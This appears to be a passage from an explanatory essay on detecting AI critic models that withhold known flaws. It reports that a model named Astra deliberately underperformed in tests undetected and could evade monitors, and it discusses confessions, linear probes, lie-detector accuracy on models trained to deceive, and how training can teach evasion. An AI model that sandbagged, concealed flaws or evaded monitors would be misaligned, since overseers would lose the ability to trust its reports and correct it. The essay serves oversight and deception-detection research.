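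OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Sify reports that Astra deliberately underperformed in some of those tests without being detected, which is the behaviour most like a critic leaving out a flaw it knows about. Forkast gives a possible reason, reporting that a measure of the model's control over its own reasoning text rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

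These results show how well Astra can evade monitoring when told to, not that it tends to do so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and reports that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. But the decline still matters, because an auditor who suspects deliberate concealment has to consider what a critic can hide.

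Future model designs could make the problem worse. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more of their work without writing it down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique so far that people can't follow a model's reasoning at all.

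Confessions might then become more useful, because Barak and colleagues found that they work even when a model writes no reasoning. For now, they don't fully replace monitoring a model's reasoning. In a preliminary comparison, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the reasoning, but adding a confession to the reasoning sometimes helped. Many of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced a model rather than whether the model had done something wrong, which may have put confessions at a disadvantage.

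### Looking for the knowledge in the activations

If a critic recognises a flaw without mentioning it anywhere, its activations may still contain a trace of the flaw. Researchers look for such traces with linear probes. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total might indicate that the model is lying. Researchers choose the weights using examples in which they already know whether the model was lying.

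In the contest, probes correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model across many tests, which gave the blue team useful evidence about that model. But harmless quirks in other models also triggered the probes, and the team found it hard to tell which results to trust.

Cooney and colleagues tested probes and other detectors on a wider range of models. When prompts led 31 open-weight models to lie, detection worked better on the more capable models. It worked much worse on 13 models that had learned to lie through training.

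| Detector | Evidence it uses | Median balanced accuracy on models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | The model's written reasoning | 0.82 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations after someone asks the model whether it lied | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | Activations | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | The probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 |

The last three detectors had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies. The "Did you lie?" probe still worked when prompts produced one of the same hidden behaviours, so its failures seem to come from training the model to conceal something. This is a problem for auditors, because a critic that withholds flaws may well have learned to do so in training. Wang and colleagues also found that probes did worse than asking a model whether a statement was false.

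Even the better results wouldn't justify accusing a critic. On Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest models Cooney and colleagues tested, the best detector that used activations from a single layer and didn't read the reasoning reached 0.84. If a critic deliberately omitted a flaw in 50 of 1,000 reviews, a detector that correctly classified 84% of those reviews and 84% of the honest ones would flag 42 of the 50, along with 152 honest reviews. Only about one warning in five would be correct. Cooney and colleagues think such detectors may still be useful alongside other methods, for example to choose which reviews people should check more carefully.

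Omissions are also hard for probes to detect because there is no false sentence to examine. An auditor could train a probe on a critic's activations as it reads flawed lines of code, but would need labelled flaws. The probe might learn to recognise the flaws that people notice instead of those the critic recognises, so it could miss the omissions that the auditor most needs to find.

Developers might train a critic until the detector stops flagging it, but *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a lie detector can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector. This training reduced deception when the detector caught a high share of lies, the model learned from examples it hadn't generated itself, and the training limited how far the model's behaviour could change. The accuracy Cooney and colleagues measured on trained liars suggests that catching a high share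 of lies may be hard.

All of these tests are also circular, as Cooney and colleagues explain. To show that a detector has caught a lie, researchers need evidence that the model believes something else, and finding that evidence is a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on models whose hidden beliefs they can already reveal in some other way. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that others had trained to deceive or conceal, and for most families found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

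One study tested for hidden beliefs by giving models tasks that depended on the belief without asking about it. For example, some of the models had learned to infer a user's gender and deny knowing it. When new questions made gender relevant, these models still adjusted their answers to it 60–78% of the time.

An auditor could look for similar evidence from a critic by asking it to write new code that uses the function under review. If the critic repeatedly adds protection against a timing bug that it never reported, it probably knows about the bug. The auditor would need to compare this with how often the critic adds the same protection around sound functions, since careful programmers do that too. Like most of the other methods, this one requires the auditor to have some idea of which flaw to look for.
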